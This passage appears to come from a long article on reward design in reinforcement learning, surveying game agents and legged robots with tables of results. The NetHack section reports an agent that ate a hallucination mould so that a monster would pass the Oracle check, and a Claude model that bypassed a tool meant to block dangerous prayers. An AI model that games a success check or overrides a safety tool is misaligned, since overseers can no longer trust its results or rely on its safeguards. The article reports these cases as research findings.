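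These accounts suggest that the Stratego program used a simple reward, and the match shows how well a program can play without training on human games. But a single successful program cannot show whether shaping would have helped it learn sooner, so Stratego is weaker evidence than the matched pairs in Generals.io on whether the benefit of shaping fades.

The Stratego program Ataraxos is evidence that better learning methods can take the place of more computation. DeepMind's earlier Stratego program, DeepNash, also learned through self-play and reached expert level in 2022. Clubic's *Après les échecs et le Go, l'IA fait tomber Stratego* reports that repeating DeepNash's training would cost several million dollars, while training Ataraxos would cost less than $8,000 at 2025 prices. Cheaper computers can't explain a gap of that size over three years, so most of it must come from better learning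 methods. A designer deciding whether a bonus is worth writing therefore has to guess how quickly both algorithms and hardware will improve.

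## When do learners need human examples to begin?

The Generals.io researchers used human games in 2025 but not in 2026. DeepMind had earlier made a similar change in Go. In an online exchange about this kind of progress, one commenter called human priors "a temporary bootstrapping mechanism until we develop approaches that can learn effectively from scratch." On this view, researchers first train a system to imitate people and then add reinforcement learning, but eventually learn to skip the imitation.

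Another commenter replied that human priors are "a mechanism to help the search process", and that some tasks have so many possible solutions that starting without priors would probably be very difficult. They acknowledged that nobody may yet have used enough computation to find out.

The best evidence comes from games in which an untrained player almost never scores.

### StarCraft II

In StarCraft II, players gather resources, build armies and try to destroy all of each other's buildings. A game lasts about ten minutes and involves thousands of actions, each chosen from roughly 10²⁶ possibilities. In 2019 DeepMind's AlphaStar reached Grandmaster level, ranking above 99.8% of ranked human players.

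AlphaStar's main reward was as simple as AlphaGo Zero's: +1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss, with no discounting. But its designers thought it would never discover enough strategies by itself. If an agent that has learned to fight with ground units starts building aircraft, it will use them badly and lose more often, so training pushes it back to ground units. To find out that aircraft can win, it would have to make thousands of good decisions in a row by luck.

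Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues, in *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, describe three uses of human games to deal with this:

- **Imitation at the start.** The network learned to predict players' actions in 971,000 recorded games by people in the top 22%. It then trained further on 16,000 wins by stronger players.
- **A penalty for drifting.** During reinforcement learning, the agent paid a penalty when its action probabilities differed from those of the network that imitated people. The penalty uses a measure called KL divergence, which is zero when two policies give every action the same probability.
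- **Rewards for following human strategies.** In some games the agent received a summary of a strategy from a human game, including the first 20 buildings and units. It earned extra reward for matching the summary. In other games it was free to choose its own strategy.

The researchers tested these on one map, with one of the game's three races and a limit of 10 billion training steps. Each of the last three rows adds something to the row above it.

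| Training | Elo rating |
|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning without human games | 149 |
| Imitation only | 936 |
| Imitation, then reinforcement learning | 1,020 |
| Plus the penalty for drifting | 1,400 |
| Plus rewards for following human strategies | 1,540 |

On this scale, a bot that never acts is rated 0 and the game's own "very easy" bot is rated 418, so the agent that learned without human games was worse than a bot meant for beginners.

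The penalty produced the largest gain after imitation, adding 380 points, whereas reinforcement learning alone had added only 84. Human games therefore did more than give the agent a starting point. They also kept it near a wide range of human strategies while it learned which ones won.

This is strong evidence that human games helped AlphaStar, but it doesn't show that StarCraft is impossible to learn without them, because the test used one learning method and a limited amount of training. OpenAI Five learned Dota 2 without imitating human games, though it had a detailed reward, scripts and a restricted choice of heroes. A detailed reward may provide some of the guidance that AlphaStar got from human examples.

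### Montezuma's Revenge

Montezuma's Revenge is an Atari game in which the player explores rooms, collects keys and treasure, and avoids traps. To reach the first key, the player has to climb down a ladder, get down a rope, climb down another ladder, jump over a moving skull and climb up a third ladder. The chance of doing all this at random is the product of the chances for each part. If each part had a 1 in 10 chance, one attempt in 100,000 would succeed.

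Salimans and Chen (2018) report in *Learning Montezuma's Revenge from a Single Demonstration* that random play earns a reward about once every half a million steps. They overcame this by using one recording of a person playing for about 15 minutes and scoring 71,500 points. The person used a tool to rewind the game and correct mistakes.

The agent began training near the end of the recording, where it needed only a few good actions to score. It learned by trying actions from there, not by copying the player's. Once at least 20% of its attempts matched the player's score from that point on, the starting point moved a little earlier, so the agent had to discover only a short new stretch of the game at a time. In the unforgiving corridor of 20 steps, this method would need on the order of 20², or 400, steps, compared with about 2.1 million for a random learner.

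The agent eventually scored 74,500 from the start of the game, slightly more than the person did. It picked up extra diamonds and used a key that reappears after a while, which the researchers hadn't known about. The recording showed the agent where to practise without limiting it to what the person had done.

The result was fragile, though. When the researchers gave each action a 25% chance of being replaced by the previous one, the average score fell to 10,000. The method also did much worse on some other games, such as Pitfall.

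#### Returning before exploring

In *First return, then explore* (2020, published in *Nature* in 2021), Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues replaced the human recording with routes that a program found by itself. They argued that earlier learners had explored badly for two reasons. A learner could lose track of a promising area after spending time elsewhere (detachment). It could also fail to get back to a distant area because it kept taking random actions on the way (derailment). If 5% of actions are random and the route back needs 100 exact actions, the learner has a 0.6% chance of completing it without a random action.

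Their method, Go-Explore, repeats these steps:

1. Choose a promising place from an archive of places already reached.
2. Return there directly by loading a saved state of the game.
3. Explore from there with random actions.
4. Add any new places to the archive, and keep the better route when two routes lead to the same place.

The program shrinks each screen image to a coarse picture and treats matching pictures as the same place, which keeps the archive to a manageable size.

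Go-Explore's first stage produces action sequences that work only if the game behaves identically each time. A second stage therefore trains a policy by moving the starting point backwards along Go-Explore's own routes instead of the human recording. The researchers add random repeats of actions during this stage so that the policy learns to cope with them.

They also tried giving the program some knowledge of the games. This version defines a place by the character's room and position, and in Montezuma's Revenge also by the level and the keys collected.

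| | Montezuma's Revenge | Pitfall |
|---|---|---|
| Average human | 4,753 | 6,463 |
| Best earlier program | 11,618 | 0 |
| Go-Explore | 43,791 | 6,954 |
| Go-Explore with knowledge of the game | 1,731,645 | 102,571 |

Go-Explore beat the earlier programs without any human examples or added knowledge. But adding knowledge of what counted as a new place raised its score in Montezuma's Revenge about 40-fold, above the human world record of 1.2 million. This knowledge didn't change the game's reward or specify how to play. The handwritten memory of the Generals.io agent similarly organised information without specifying a strategy.

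Ecoffet and colleagues also tested Go-Explore on a simulated robot arm that had to put an object on a particular shelf, sometimes behind a latched door. The only reward came at the end. A standard learner never received it in a billion frames of training. Another learner received a bonus for reaching new places, using Go-Explore's definition of a new place, and also failed, even with 50 times as much experience as Go-Explore. The final Go-Explore policies succeeded in 99% of trials. This suggests that returning reliably to earlier places was essential, and that a good definition of a new place was not enough.

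The main limitation is that loading a saved state requires a simulator. The researchers also built a version that learns a policy for returning to earlier states, which removes that requirement but gives the learner more to learn.

### Minecraft

Minecraft takes place in a huge, randomly generated world of blocks. To get a diamond, a player has to collect wood, make a wooden pickaxe, use it to mine stone for a stone pickaxe, and then find and smelt iron for an iron pickaxe. Experienced players need about 20 minutes, or 24,000 actions at 20 per second.

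In *Video PreTraining (VPT)*, Baker, Akkaya and colleagues (2022) taught an agent to play from online videos. Videos don't record which keys the player pressed, so OpenAI paid people to play while it recorded their keystrokes and mouse movements. A network trained on about 2,000 hours of these recordings learned to work out each action from the frames before and after it. It then labelled about 70,000 hours of online video, and a second network learned to imitate the labelled play.

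The next stage was reinforcement learning, with a reward for each item on the way to a diamond pickaxe. An agent that started from random parameters received almost no reward and never learned to collect logs reliably. Even when it faces a tree, an agent has to hold the attack button for 60 steps in a row to get a log. If it presses the button with probability one half at each step, its chance of success is (1/2)⁶⁰, or about one in a quintillion.

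Agents that began with imitation did much better. The best one first imitated the whole collection and then videos of the early game. After reinforcement learning, it found diamonds in almost 20% of ten-minute episodes and made a diamond pickaxe in 2.5%. People attempting the same task found diamonds 15% of the time and made the pickaxe 12% of the time.

As in StarCraft, the agent still needed human play after the start. Without a penalty for drifting from the imitation policy, it stopped improving after about 100,000 episodes and never got past simple wooden items. Baker and colleagues think it forgot later skills while it practised the earlier ones. For example, the imitation policy was trained on human play that included using furnaces, but an agent that has no iron yet gets no reward for retaining that skill.

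#### Diamonds without human play

DreamerV3 is the main evidence that this help was temporary. *Mastering diverse control tasks through world models* (Hafner, Pasukonis et al., 2025) describes it as the first algorithm to collect diamonds in Minecraft from scratch, "without human data or curricula". DreamerV3 learns a world model of the game and trains its policy on short sequences of play simulated with that model, which lets it learn more from each step in the real game.

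The agent found at least one diamond within 100 million steps in all ten training runs, each of which took about nine days on one GPU. But even by the end of training, it found diamonds in only 0.4% of episodes.

DreamerV3 also had several kinds of help. An earlier account, Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues (2023), in *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models*, gives the details:

- The agent earned +1 the first time in each episode that it obtained each of 12 items. They begin with a log, continue through wooden and stone tools, a furnace and an iron pickaxe, and end with the diamond.
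- It gained or lost 0.01 for each heart of health, although the researchers did not check whether this helped.
- As well as the screen, it received a count of every item it held and the largest number it had held so far, which told it which milestones it had reached.
- It could craft an item with a single action, without dragging objects around a menu.
- Blocks broke faster than in the normal game, because an agent that picks actions at random can't hold a button down for long. The software also held the jump key down for long enough to work.

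Scientific American contrasts DreamerV3 with earlier systems that relied on human videos or on researchers leading them through the steps. DreamerV3 had no videos, but its list of 12 rewards provided some of the same guidance, because a person had to know that a furnace is useful for getting a diamond to write the list.

DreamerV3 and the OpenAI agent both had milestone rewards, so those rewards can't explain why only DreamerV3 succeeded from scratch. DreamerV3's easier controls probably explain much of the difference. If a log takes 5 presses instead of 60, for example, the chance of collecting one at random rises from one in a quintillion to one in 32. Hafner and colleagues also trained three older algorithms in their version of the game. The weakest, PPO, averaged a return of 5.1, or about five milestones, while OpenAI's agent had not reliably reached the first.

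None of the three older algorithms found a diamond, though some reached the iron pickaxe. So the new learning method mattered too, especially for the last steps. But the comparison doesn't show that DreamerV3 could have learned from scratch with an ordinary mouse and keyboard.

#### Back to recorded play

The next version, Dreamer 4, used human play again. In *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025) trained it on 2,541 hours of OpenAI's recordings and never let it practise in the real game. It learned a world model from the recordings, learned to imitate the players, and then improved by reinforcement learning inside the world model. A penalty again kept it close to the imitation policy.

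Dreamer 4 used the ordinary mouse and keyboard controls. It made an iron pickaxe in 29% of hour-long episodes and found a diamond in 0.7%. The researchers compared it with an agent that started from Gemma 3, a model already trained on text and images, and imitated the same recordings. That agent made an iron pickaxe in 11% of episodes. Reinforcement learning helped most with the hardest items, so Dreamer 4 did more than reproduce human play. The researchers still guided it by dividing the game into tasks and prompting it with each task in turn.

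| | Video PreTraining | DreamerV3 | Dreamer 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human play | About 70,000 hours of video and 2,000 of recordings | None | 2,541 hours of recordings |
| Practice in the game | About 14 billion frames | 100 million steps | None |
| Controls | Ordinary | Simplified | Ordinary |
| Maximum episode length | 10 minutes | 30 minutes | 60 minutes |
| Episodes with a diamond | Almost 20% | 0.4% | 0.7% |

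In the last row, the agent with the most human play and the most practice found diamonds much more often than the others, even though it had the least time. The conditions differed too much to rank the methods by these results.

Dreamer 4 might need fewer recordings of players' actions than it used. Its world model's predictions were almost as accurate when the researchers kept all the video but included the actions for only 100 hours of it. Future systems might therefore learn mostly from ordinary video, which is much easier to collect than recordings of key presses, though people would still have to make the videos.

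### NetHack

NetHack is a difficult dungeon game in which the levels change every time and death ends the game. According to *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025), people often take years to win once, even with written guides. The paper also repeats a judgement from 2020 that the full game is beyond reinforcement learning.

An untrained agent wins far too rarely for winning to be a useful reward, and the game's score is a poor replacement. *Hierarchical Behaviour Spaces* (2026) points out that an agent can keep scoring by staying on the first level and killing weak monsters as they appear. The paper's method rewards exploration instead. Because the map is finite, an agent can keep earning this reward only by going deeper.

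Agents also need help with the controls. *Scalable Option Learning in High-Throughput Environments* (2025) describes a standard version of the task in which the agent can choose to eat but often can't select the food, so it eventually starves. The researchers fixed this by making the eat action pick an available item at random, much like holding down the jump key in Minecraft.

Another approach takes knowledge of the game from a language model. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) recounts a 2024 experiment in which researchers trained a reward model on a language model's judgements of what looked like progress. One task was to reach a character called the Oracle, which earlier methods often failed to do. The new agent succeeded in 40% of attempts, but it did so by eating a mould that causes hallucinations, which made monsters on the screen keep changing their appearance. When a monster beside the agent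 happened to look like the Oracle, the environment counted the task as complete. The language model's knowledge helped the agent explore, but the agent used that help to exploit a mistake in how the environment checked for success.

More recent work trains or uses language models as the players. *Up and Down the Abstraction Ladder* (2026) uses imitation followed by reinforcement learning, the same order as AlphaStar. *Agent Plasticity* (2026) follows agents that improve by building up tools and rules from experience. In one example, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 had a tool that blocked prayer when it was likely to be dangerous. At the first checkpoint, the model bypassed the tool, prayed and died with a score of 576. It then added a rule to pray only through the tool. At the tenth checkpoint, it followed the rule, recovered from 8 hit points to full health and reached a score of 25,822.

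These are two selected games, and later agents sometimes still bypassed the tool and died. The games show that a language model can improve at NetHack through its own experience, but this model had already learned from an enormous amount of human text. For now, NetHack fits the view that human knowledge helps make a large search manageable. We can't tell from NetHack whether that knowledge will always be necessary, because the agents that start without it use different rewards and controls.

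### When luck is enough

The resources an untrained policy needs to earn its first reward explain much of the difference between these games. If the policy has a chance p of earning a reward in each attempt, and each attempt uses c units of resources, it will use about c/p units on average before its first success. Human examples are most useful when p is tiny or c is large.

In Go, p is 1, because every finished game has a winner. In Montezuma's Revenge, a billion random steps would contain about 2,000 rewards, so a learner with a fast simulator can find the first key. The difficulty is finding the rewards after that. In Minecraft with ordinary controls, a learner starting from random actions can't collect even the first log.

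People can make a learner's first success more likely without providing examples of play. The Generals.io paper moved the bases closer together, and the DreamerV3 paper made blocks break faster. Go-Explore starts each search from the most promising places found so far. So a learner that no longer needs human examples may still depend on people to make its first success easier.

Self-play also helps because the opponent improves along with the learner, but it works only if beginners can finish a game. Two untrained StarCraft players may never destroy all of each other's buildings, and a draw gives no reward.

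Even for a competent player, the choice of opponent matters. StarCraft strategies can form cycles, in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, so an agent that plays only its current self can forget how to beat older strategies. Vinyals and colleagues compared several ways of choosing opponents:

| Opponents during training | Elo rating |
|---|---|
| All past versions equally | 1,143 |
| Past versions, mostly those that are hard to beat | 1,273 |
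| The current version only | 1,519 |
| Half the current version, half hard-to-beat past versions | 1,540 |

Playing every past version equally wasted many games on opponents that the agent almost always beat. The last two ratings are close, but the agent that played only its current self was more likely to forget how to beat its older versions. All of these agents had human data, so good opponents supplemented the human games.

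Montezuma's Revenge, Minecraft and NetHack have no opponent that improves with the learner, so tasks of the right difficulty have to come from something else, such as a demonstration, a list of milestones or an archive of places to return to.

Researchers can often stop using human examples once they have a better method or a faster simulator, but this is less likely when practice is risky. Hafner and colleagues trained Dreamer 4 without practice in Minecraft partly because they were interested in robots. Letting a half-trained policy practise on a robot is often unsafe, and researchers can't undo its mistakes, such as a dropped glass, by loading a saved state.

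## Robots: is a simple reward enough to say what is wanted?

Engineers usually train walking robots in simulation and then copy the finished policy onto the machine, because practice on a real robot is slow and risky. Ha, Lee and colleagues (2024) report in *Learning-based legged locomotion; state of the art and future perspectives* that one simulator can produce nearly a million steps of experience per second on a graphics processor.

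Simulators are only roughly accurate. Most treat contact between the feet and the ground as rigid, and a simulated leg can shake violently without wearing out. A policy trained only to maximise speed may come to rely on these errors and then fail on a real robot.

A robot's goal is also harder to write down than a game's. DeepMind (2017) pointed out that the goal in Go is to win, whereas it is hard to describe how to do a backflip, or even a jump. In the hindsight experiments, a program could check whether a box was at its target, but there is no equally simple test for walking well.

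### What a robot learns from speed alone

In *Adversarial Motion Priors Make Good Substitutes for Complex Reward Functions* (2022), Escontrela, Peng and colleagues trained a simulated four-legged robot, rewarding it only for matching a commanded speed and turning rate. It learned to move by vibrating its feet against the ground. It did the stated task well, moving at 0.42 metres per second when told to go at 0.4.

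The vibrating policy had a cost of transport of 14.0, which is the energy used divided by the robot's weight times the distance travelled. At a value of 1, the robot uses as much energy to travel a metre as it would need to lift itself a metre. Adding 13 hand-written terms to the reward lowered the value to 1.5 at almost the same speed. The researchers thought the vibrating policy was too violent to try on a real robot.

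More training would probably not have helped, because the vibrating robot, unlike the unshaped Generals.io agents, had already found a good way to earn its reward. The designer has to change the goal rather than add potential-based shaping, which would have preserved the best policy when that policy may itself be the problem.

A supporter of simple rewards could fairly reply that speed was never the real goal. If the reward were the distance a robot covers over its working life, a policy that wrecked the motors would score badly, and in principle no one would need a separate term for vibration. But learning from this reward would require either a simulator that models wear accurately or many robots to break. Many of the extra terms make up for what simulators leave out.

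### A walking reward, term by term

Ha and colleagues describe the usual reward as a weighted sum, r = c₁r₁ + c₂r₂ + …, in which an engineer picks each term and tunes each weight. They say there are no general rules for choosing the terms.

A widely copied example comes from Rudin, Hoeller and colleagues (2021), in *Learning to Walk in Minutes Using Massively Parallel Deep Reinforcement Learning*, who trained thousands of simulated four-legged robots at once. They describe nine terms. Escontrela and colleagues published a version with 15, which supplied the 13 hand-written terms in their experiment:

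| What the term measures | Formula | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Matching the commanded speed | exp(−‖v* − v‖) | 1.0 |
| Matching the commanded turning rate | exp(−‖ω* − ω‖) | 0.5 |
| Moving up and down | v_z² | −2 |
| Rolling and pitching | ‖ω_xy‖ | −0.05 |
| Tilting the body | ‖g_xy‖ | −0.01 |
| Taking long steps | time each foot spends in the air | 1.0 |
| Hitting the ground hard | force above a maximum | −1.0 |
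| Touching things with parts other than the feet | number of such contacts | −1 |
| Using torque | ‖τ‖ | −0.00001 |
| Accelerating the joints | ‖θ̈‖ | −0.00000025 |
| Changing the action | ‖aₜ − aₜ₋₁‖ | −0.01 |
| Bending a joint past its lower limit | angle past the limit | −10 |
| Bending a joint past its upper limit | angle past the limit | −10 |
| Exceeding the torque limit | torque above the limit | −0.0002 |
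| Failing, which ends the episode | 1 if it happens | −0.5 |

v* and ω* are the commands, v and ω are the robot's actual motion, and g_xy is the part of gravity that points sideways relative to the robot's body, which is zero when the body is level. τ is the torque, or turning force, at the joints, and θ̈ is the joints' acceleration.

The first term gives partial credit. If the command is 1 metre per second, a robot that matches it earns 1 per step, one that moves at half that speed earns 0.61, and one that stands still earns 0.37. The learner therefore gets some feedback from any small improvement.

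The weights also determine how the terms trade off against each other. Moving up or down at half a metre per second reduces the reward by 2 × 0.5² = 0.5, the same amount as moving about 0.7 metres per second too slowly. An engineer is unlikely to think these two errors are exactly equally bad, but choosing the two weights means the robot is trained as if they were.

No reward term measures foot clearance, which is how high a foot rises above the ground. The reward for long steps encourages it indirectly, because a foot that stays in the air longer tends to rise higher.

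Long lists also make mistakes more likely. In the published formulas for the two joint limits, the minimum and maximum are swapped, so as written they would reward the robot for bending its joints too far. The table above shows what the researchers evidently meant. The error is probably only in print, but someone could easily make the same mistake in code.

### Requirements and aids to learning

One test of whether a reward term states a real requirement is whether anyone would mind if the finished robot ignored it. Breaking a joint or torque limit can damage the robot, as can hard impacts and knocking a knee against a step, so the terms that penalize these state real requirements. Extra training under a simpler reward would not make a robot meet these requirements unless it happened to need to for speed.

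Other terms express a preference about how the robot moves. Rudin and colleagues rewarded long steps because the gait looked better. A buyer might care about appearance, but a robot with short steps could still do its job. Low torque and smooth actions are partly a preference and partly a requirement, since they save energy and protect the motors.

The partial credit for being nearly at the right speed is the clearest aid to learning. Someone might accept only a robot that follows its commands closely, but an untrained robot would almost never do that, so it would almost never earn a sparse reward.

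Even the main term of a reward may describe the wrong task. In *No More Marching*, Dugar, Gadde and colleagues (2025) wanted a humanoid to move to a nearby position and face a given direction, as it might when carrying boxes between shelves. Controllers trained to follow speed commands tend to march to such a target with many small steps. The researchers rejected a sparse reward, given only on arrival, as impractical. Separate rewards for position and direction were very hard to balance, and some settings made the robot walk to the spot, stop and then turn.

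Their solution was to imagine a set of points fixed to the robot and the same set at the target, and to reward the robot for reducing the average squared distance between matching points. For small turns this distance is

d = (distance to target)² + I × (angle still to turn)²

where I is the average squared distance of the points from their centre. With the points on a circle of radius half a metre, facing about 57 degrees the wrong way counts roughly as much as standing half a metre away. The designer still chooses an exchange rate, but the size of a circle is easier to picture than two abstract weights. Dugar and colleagues found that a circle about as large as the robot's stride worked well. They kept the usual terms for style and smoothness.

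### Making the terrain do the work

One way to shorten the list is to make the environment harder. Heess, TB and colleagues (2017), in *Emergence of Locomotion Behaviours in Rich Environments*, trained three simulated bodies to cross courses with hurdles, gaps, walls and low platforms. The courses changed every episode.

The main reward was for forward speed, with a small penalty for torque. The two-legged walker also lost points if its torso left a permitted range of heights and angles. The four-legged body and the humanoid lost points for straying from the centre of the track, and the humanoid earned a small reward for each step without falling. No body earned a reward for jumping or crouching, and each kept the same reward on every terrain.

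The walker learned to jump over hurdles nearly as tall as itself and to crouch under platforms. Heess and colleagues suggest that variety helps because easy obstacles prepare a learner for harder ones, and because a strange trick that works on flat ground is likely to fail somewhere on a varied course. They found that learning was faster when the obstacles became gradually harder along the course.

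This is good evidence that a designer need not write a separate reward for each skill, as *Reward is Enough* later argued using the example of a squirrel. But someone had to design the obstacles, and the experiment was entirely in simulation. The movements were also not always ones an engineer would want. *Training in Task Space to Speed Up and Guide Reinforcement Learning* describes the humanoid's motion as probably not optimal. A gait that trips on varied ground earns less reward, but a gait that wastes energy or would break a motor doesn't necessarily.

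### Saving energy

Fu, Kumar and colleagues (2021), in *Minimizing Energy Consumption Leads to the Emergence of Gaits in Legged Robots*, replaced most of the usual penalties with one for energy. Their reward for a four-legged robot with target speed v* was

r = −20|vₓ − v*| − v_y² − ω² − 0.04P + 20v*

where vₓ and v_y are its forward and sideways speeds, ω is its turning rate, and P is the mechanical power at its joints. The final term is a bonus for staying upright.

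A robot that stands still earns zero reward, because the bonus cancels the penalty for missing the target speed. At a target of 0.9 metres per second, a robot that walks straight at the right speed earns 18 − 0.04P, where P is the power it uses in watts, so walking earns more than standing still if it uses less than 450 watts. The reward does not specify how to move, so the robot has to find a way that uses little power.

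The researchers trained a separate policy for each of three speeds. The robot walked at 0.375 metres per second, trotted at 0.9, and bounced with all four feet off the ground at 1.5, even though the reward had no term for gait. The real robot used the same gaits. Horses and sheep also change gait as they speed up. During training, torque, foot slip, joint speed and sudden changes in action also fell, although the reward had no terms for them either.

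Fu and colleagues then removed the two main ingredients, the energy penalty and the slightly rough ground, one at a time and found that their method needed both. Without the energy penalty, every policy made the robot tap its feet rapidly, which could burn out the motors of a real robot. With the energy penalty but perfectly flat ground, all ten training runs produced unstable, unnatural gaits.

The short formula doesn't contain everything the designers wanted. They also put a posture requirement into the rules for ending an episode, which stopped if the body dropped below 28 centimetres, rolled more than about 23 degrees or pitched more than about 11. For rough terrain, they allowed extra penalties to protect the hardware. A single policy trained on all speeds at once never learned to bounce. They got one policy to use all three gaits by first having it imitate three separate policies.

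#### Gaits without rules for gaits

*LoComposition* (Kordos, Franz and colleagues, 2026) took this further by handling each kind of requirement separately. The reward covers only the commanded motion and energy use. Hardware limits are constraints, and the robot receives a map of the ground around it to determine when a higher step is worth the energy. Nothing specifies how long a foot should stay in the air or how many feet should touch the ground.

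Training enforces the constraints by treating an episode as having ended, with some probability, when the robot violates one. If a joint exceeds its torque limit, for example, that probability can be as high as 25%, depending on the size of the violation. Rewards from that step onwards count for less, so training favours staying within the limit without anyone having to decide how to weigh torque against speed.

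Kordos and colleagues compared this with a conventional long reward based on the one from Rudin and colleagues. They also changed parts of their own method one at a time. Most versions had 12 training runs. The terrain level measures progress through increasingly difficult simulated ground. The last column gives the share of steps that broke a limit, for the worst combination of limit and joint.

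| Version | Terrain level | Cost of transport | Steps over a limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional long reward | 3.0 | 0.64 | 13.3% |
| Short reward with constraints | 3.1 | 0.28 | 0.5% |
| Short reward, plus rules about gait | 2.7 | 0.43 | 0.9% |
| Short reward, no energy term | 3.7 | 1.18 | 0.9% |
| Short reward, limits as penalties | 3.0 | 0.34 | 1.9% |
| Short reward, no map of the ground | 1.4 | – | 1.4% |
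| Short reward, no limits | 2.5 | 1.53 | 53.4% |

The robot trained with the short reward crossed terrain about as well as the one trained with the long reward, and used 56% less energy. This comparison somewhat favours the short reward, because its training directly targeted energy use and the limits in the last column, while the long reward addressed them only indirectly. The third row is clearer evidence, since it adds gait rules to an otherwise identical system. With those rules, the robot did worse on rough ground and used more energy. It kept a bounding gait, while the robot without the rules learned a more efficient trot.

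The energy term also made the gait more reliable on hardware. The version without it did best on terrain in simulation, but on the real robot it failed all five attempts at a course with two platforms and a ramp, while the version with the term succeeded in four. Without the term, the robot bounded, with all its feet off the ground about a quarter of the time, so small errors in timing mattered more. When a 20-millisecond delay was added in simulation, its speed error rose from 0.17 to 0.47 metres per second. The version with the term trotted, and its error rose only from 0.19 to 0.26.

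Knowledge about energy use applies more generally than a rule about footsteps. Kordos and colleagues trained two other four-legged robots in simulation by changing only the hardware limits and scaling the energy weight with the robot's mass, and both learned to trot. Designers still have to make some choices, such as how to define the energy penalty. The penalty Kordos and colleagues used did not account for distance travelled, which may be why their robot trotted at all speeds, unlike the one trained by Fu and colleagues.

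### Copying animals and people

A designer who cannot describe good movement may still have a recording of it. Escontrela and colleagues replaced the 13 hand-written terms with 4.5 seconds of motion capture from a German Shepherd, using a technique called adversarial motion priors. It works like this:

1. Software converts the dog's movements into movements for the robot's body, which has different proportions.
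2. A second network, the discriminator, looks at two successive moments of movement and learns to output 1 if they come from the dog and −1 if they come from the robot.
3. The robot earns a style reward of 1 − 0.25(D − 1)², or zero if that is negative, where D is the discriminator's output. It earns 1 if the discriminator takes it for the dog, 0.75 if the output is 0, and nothing at −1.
4. The total reward is 0.35 times the reward for following commands plus 0.65 times the style reward.
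5. As the robot's movements become more like the dog's, the discriminator trains on the new ones and learns to notice smaller differences.

The robot does not have to follow the recording from beginning to end. It can combine pieces of movement in new ways, and it followed commanded speeds that were not in the recording. Training took 16 hours on one graphics processor and covered about 4.2 years of simulated time.

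The robot that imitated a dog was more efficient than the one trained with hand-written terms. Its cost of transport across four speeds was between 0.93 and 1.12, compared with 1.37 to 1.54. In a test on a real robot, it switched from pacing to a canter when the commanded speed rose from 1 to 2 metres per second. But it followed commands a little less accurately. When told to go at 1.6 metres per second in simulation, it averaged 1.52, while the vibrating robot averaged 1.61.

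The researchers suggest that the robot picked up efficient habits that evolution had given dogs. If so, a few seconds of data contained useful knowledge that engineers had failed to express in 13 reward terms. Copying motion this way requires an animal whose shape is similar enough to the robot's. Dugar and colleagues point out that human motion is especially hard to convert for their humanoid because its knees bend backwards.

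#### Five terms and clean recordings

Yang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *OmniRetarget*, trained a humanoid to carry boxes, climb platforms and roll after a jump by following recorded human movements closely. Its reward has only five terms:

- matching the position, orientation and velocity of the body parts in the recording
- matching the position and orientation of any object it is moving
- a penalty for rapid changes in action
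- a penalty for passing joint limits
- a penalty for hitting itself

Earlier systems needed more reward terms partly because their recordings were faulty. When software fits a person's movements to a robot with different proportions, the feet may slide along the floor or the hands may pass through a box. Engineers added terms for foot contact, slipping and time in the air to stop the robot from copying these errors.

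Yang and colleagues corrected the recordings instead. Their software links points on the body to points on the object and the ground, then finds a robot pose that keeps these points in similar positions relative to one another. It also requires that planted feet stay still, joints stay within their limits and solid things do not overlap.

They tested the idea by training robots on recordings from their conversion method and three others, with the same reward and settings. For carrying objects, the success rate was 82% with their recordings and 71%, 51% and 4% with the others. For moving over terrain, it was 95%, against 79%, 53% and 52%. Better examples made the short reward more effective. The experiment didn't test whether a longer reward could have made up for the poor recordings.

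Even clean recordings did not suit every movement. For a backflip off a wall, the researchers stopped requiring the robot to match the angle of the feet, because its rigid foot has to meet the wall more squarely than a human foot does. They also let the robot stray further from the recording before an episode ended.

The reward has only five terms, but the first scores many details of the pose at every step, and most of the knowledge about the movement is in the recording. The robot cannot see the boxes or platforms and has to follow its recording precisely. Following a recording is a very different achievement from finding a way over a hurdle with a reward for speed.

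### Fewer than ten terms in fifteen minutes

In *Learning Sim-to-Real Humanoid Locomotion in 15 Minutes* (December 2025), Seo, Sferrazza and colleagues kept the reward hand-written but used fewer than ten terms. They report that rewards for humanoid walking often had 20 or more. The robot is rewarded for matching the commanded speed and turning rate, lifting its feet to a suitable height and staying upright. It is penalized for extreme joint positions, crossed or badly angled feet, a leaning torso and abrupt changes in action.

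They trained policies for two humanoids on flat and rough ground in 15 minutes, using one consumer graphics card, and then ran the policies on the real robots. Their rule was to add a reward term only when it proved necessary. They used nearly the same list of terms for both robots and for different learning algorithms, which suggests that the terms did not depend on the details of one machine.

Several other choices guided the robot from outside the list of terms:

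- **Termination.** An episode ended when the torso or any other part except the feet touched the ground.
- **Symmetry.** Training used mirrored experience, which encouraged the robot to walk evenly and helped it learn faster.
- **Randomised physics.** The friction, the robot's mass, the strength of its joint control and the delay before each action varied, and the simulator pushed the robot every few seconds. A policy that depended on one precise simulation would therefore do badly.
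- **Growing penalties.** The penalties started small and increased as the robot managed to stay up for longer, so that it could first learn to walk and then learn to walk neatly.

The growing penalties show the difference between describing the behaviour designers want and helping a robot learn it. The designers ultimately want the robot to avoid abrupt movements, but penalising them at full strength from the start might discourage an untrained robot from moving at all. For a similar reason, OpenAI's Dota 2 team changed its reward during training, gradually making the heroes share more of their points.

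Seo and colleagues compared learning algorithms and settings but did not compare their short reward with a long one, so their experiments cannot show how much the shorter list contributed to the speed or quality of training. Much of the speed came from their two algorithms, which reuse old experience instead of discarding it. With the same reward, PPO learned considerably more slowly. Rudin and colleagues had already trained a four-legged robot on rough ground in under 20 minutes in 2021, using a reward with nine terms, though a four-legged robot is easier to control than a humanoid.

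The researchers argue that short lists of reward terms are easier to tune, which is plausible. Trying three values for each of nine weights gives about 20,000 combinations, while 20 weights give about 3.5 billion. Nobody tests them all, but an engineer has a much better chance of understanding what each weight does when there are only nine. Fast training also makes long lists easier to tune, however. At 15 minutes a run, one graphics card can try almost 100 versions of a reward in a day, whether a person or a language model writes them.

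## How well do people and machines write detailed rewards?

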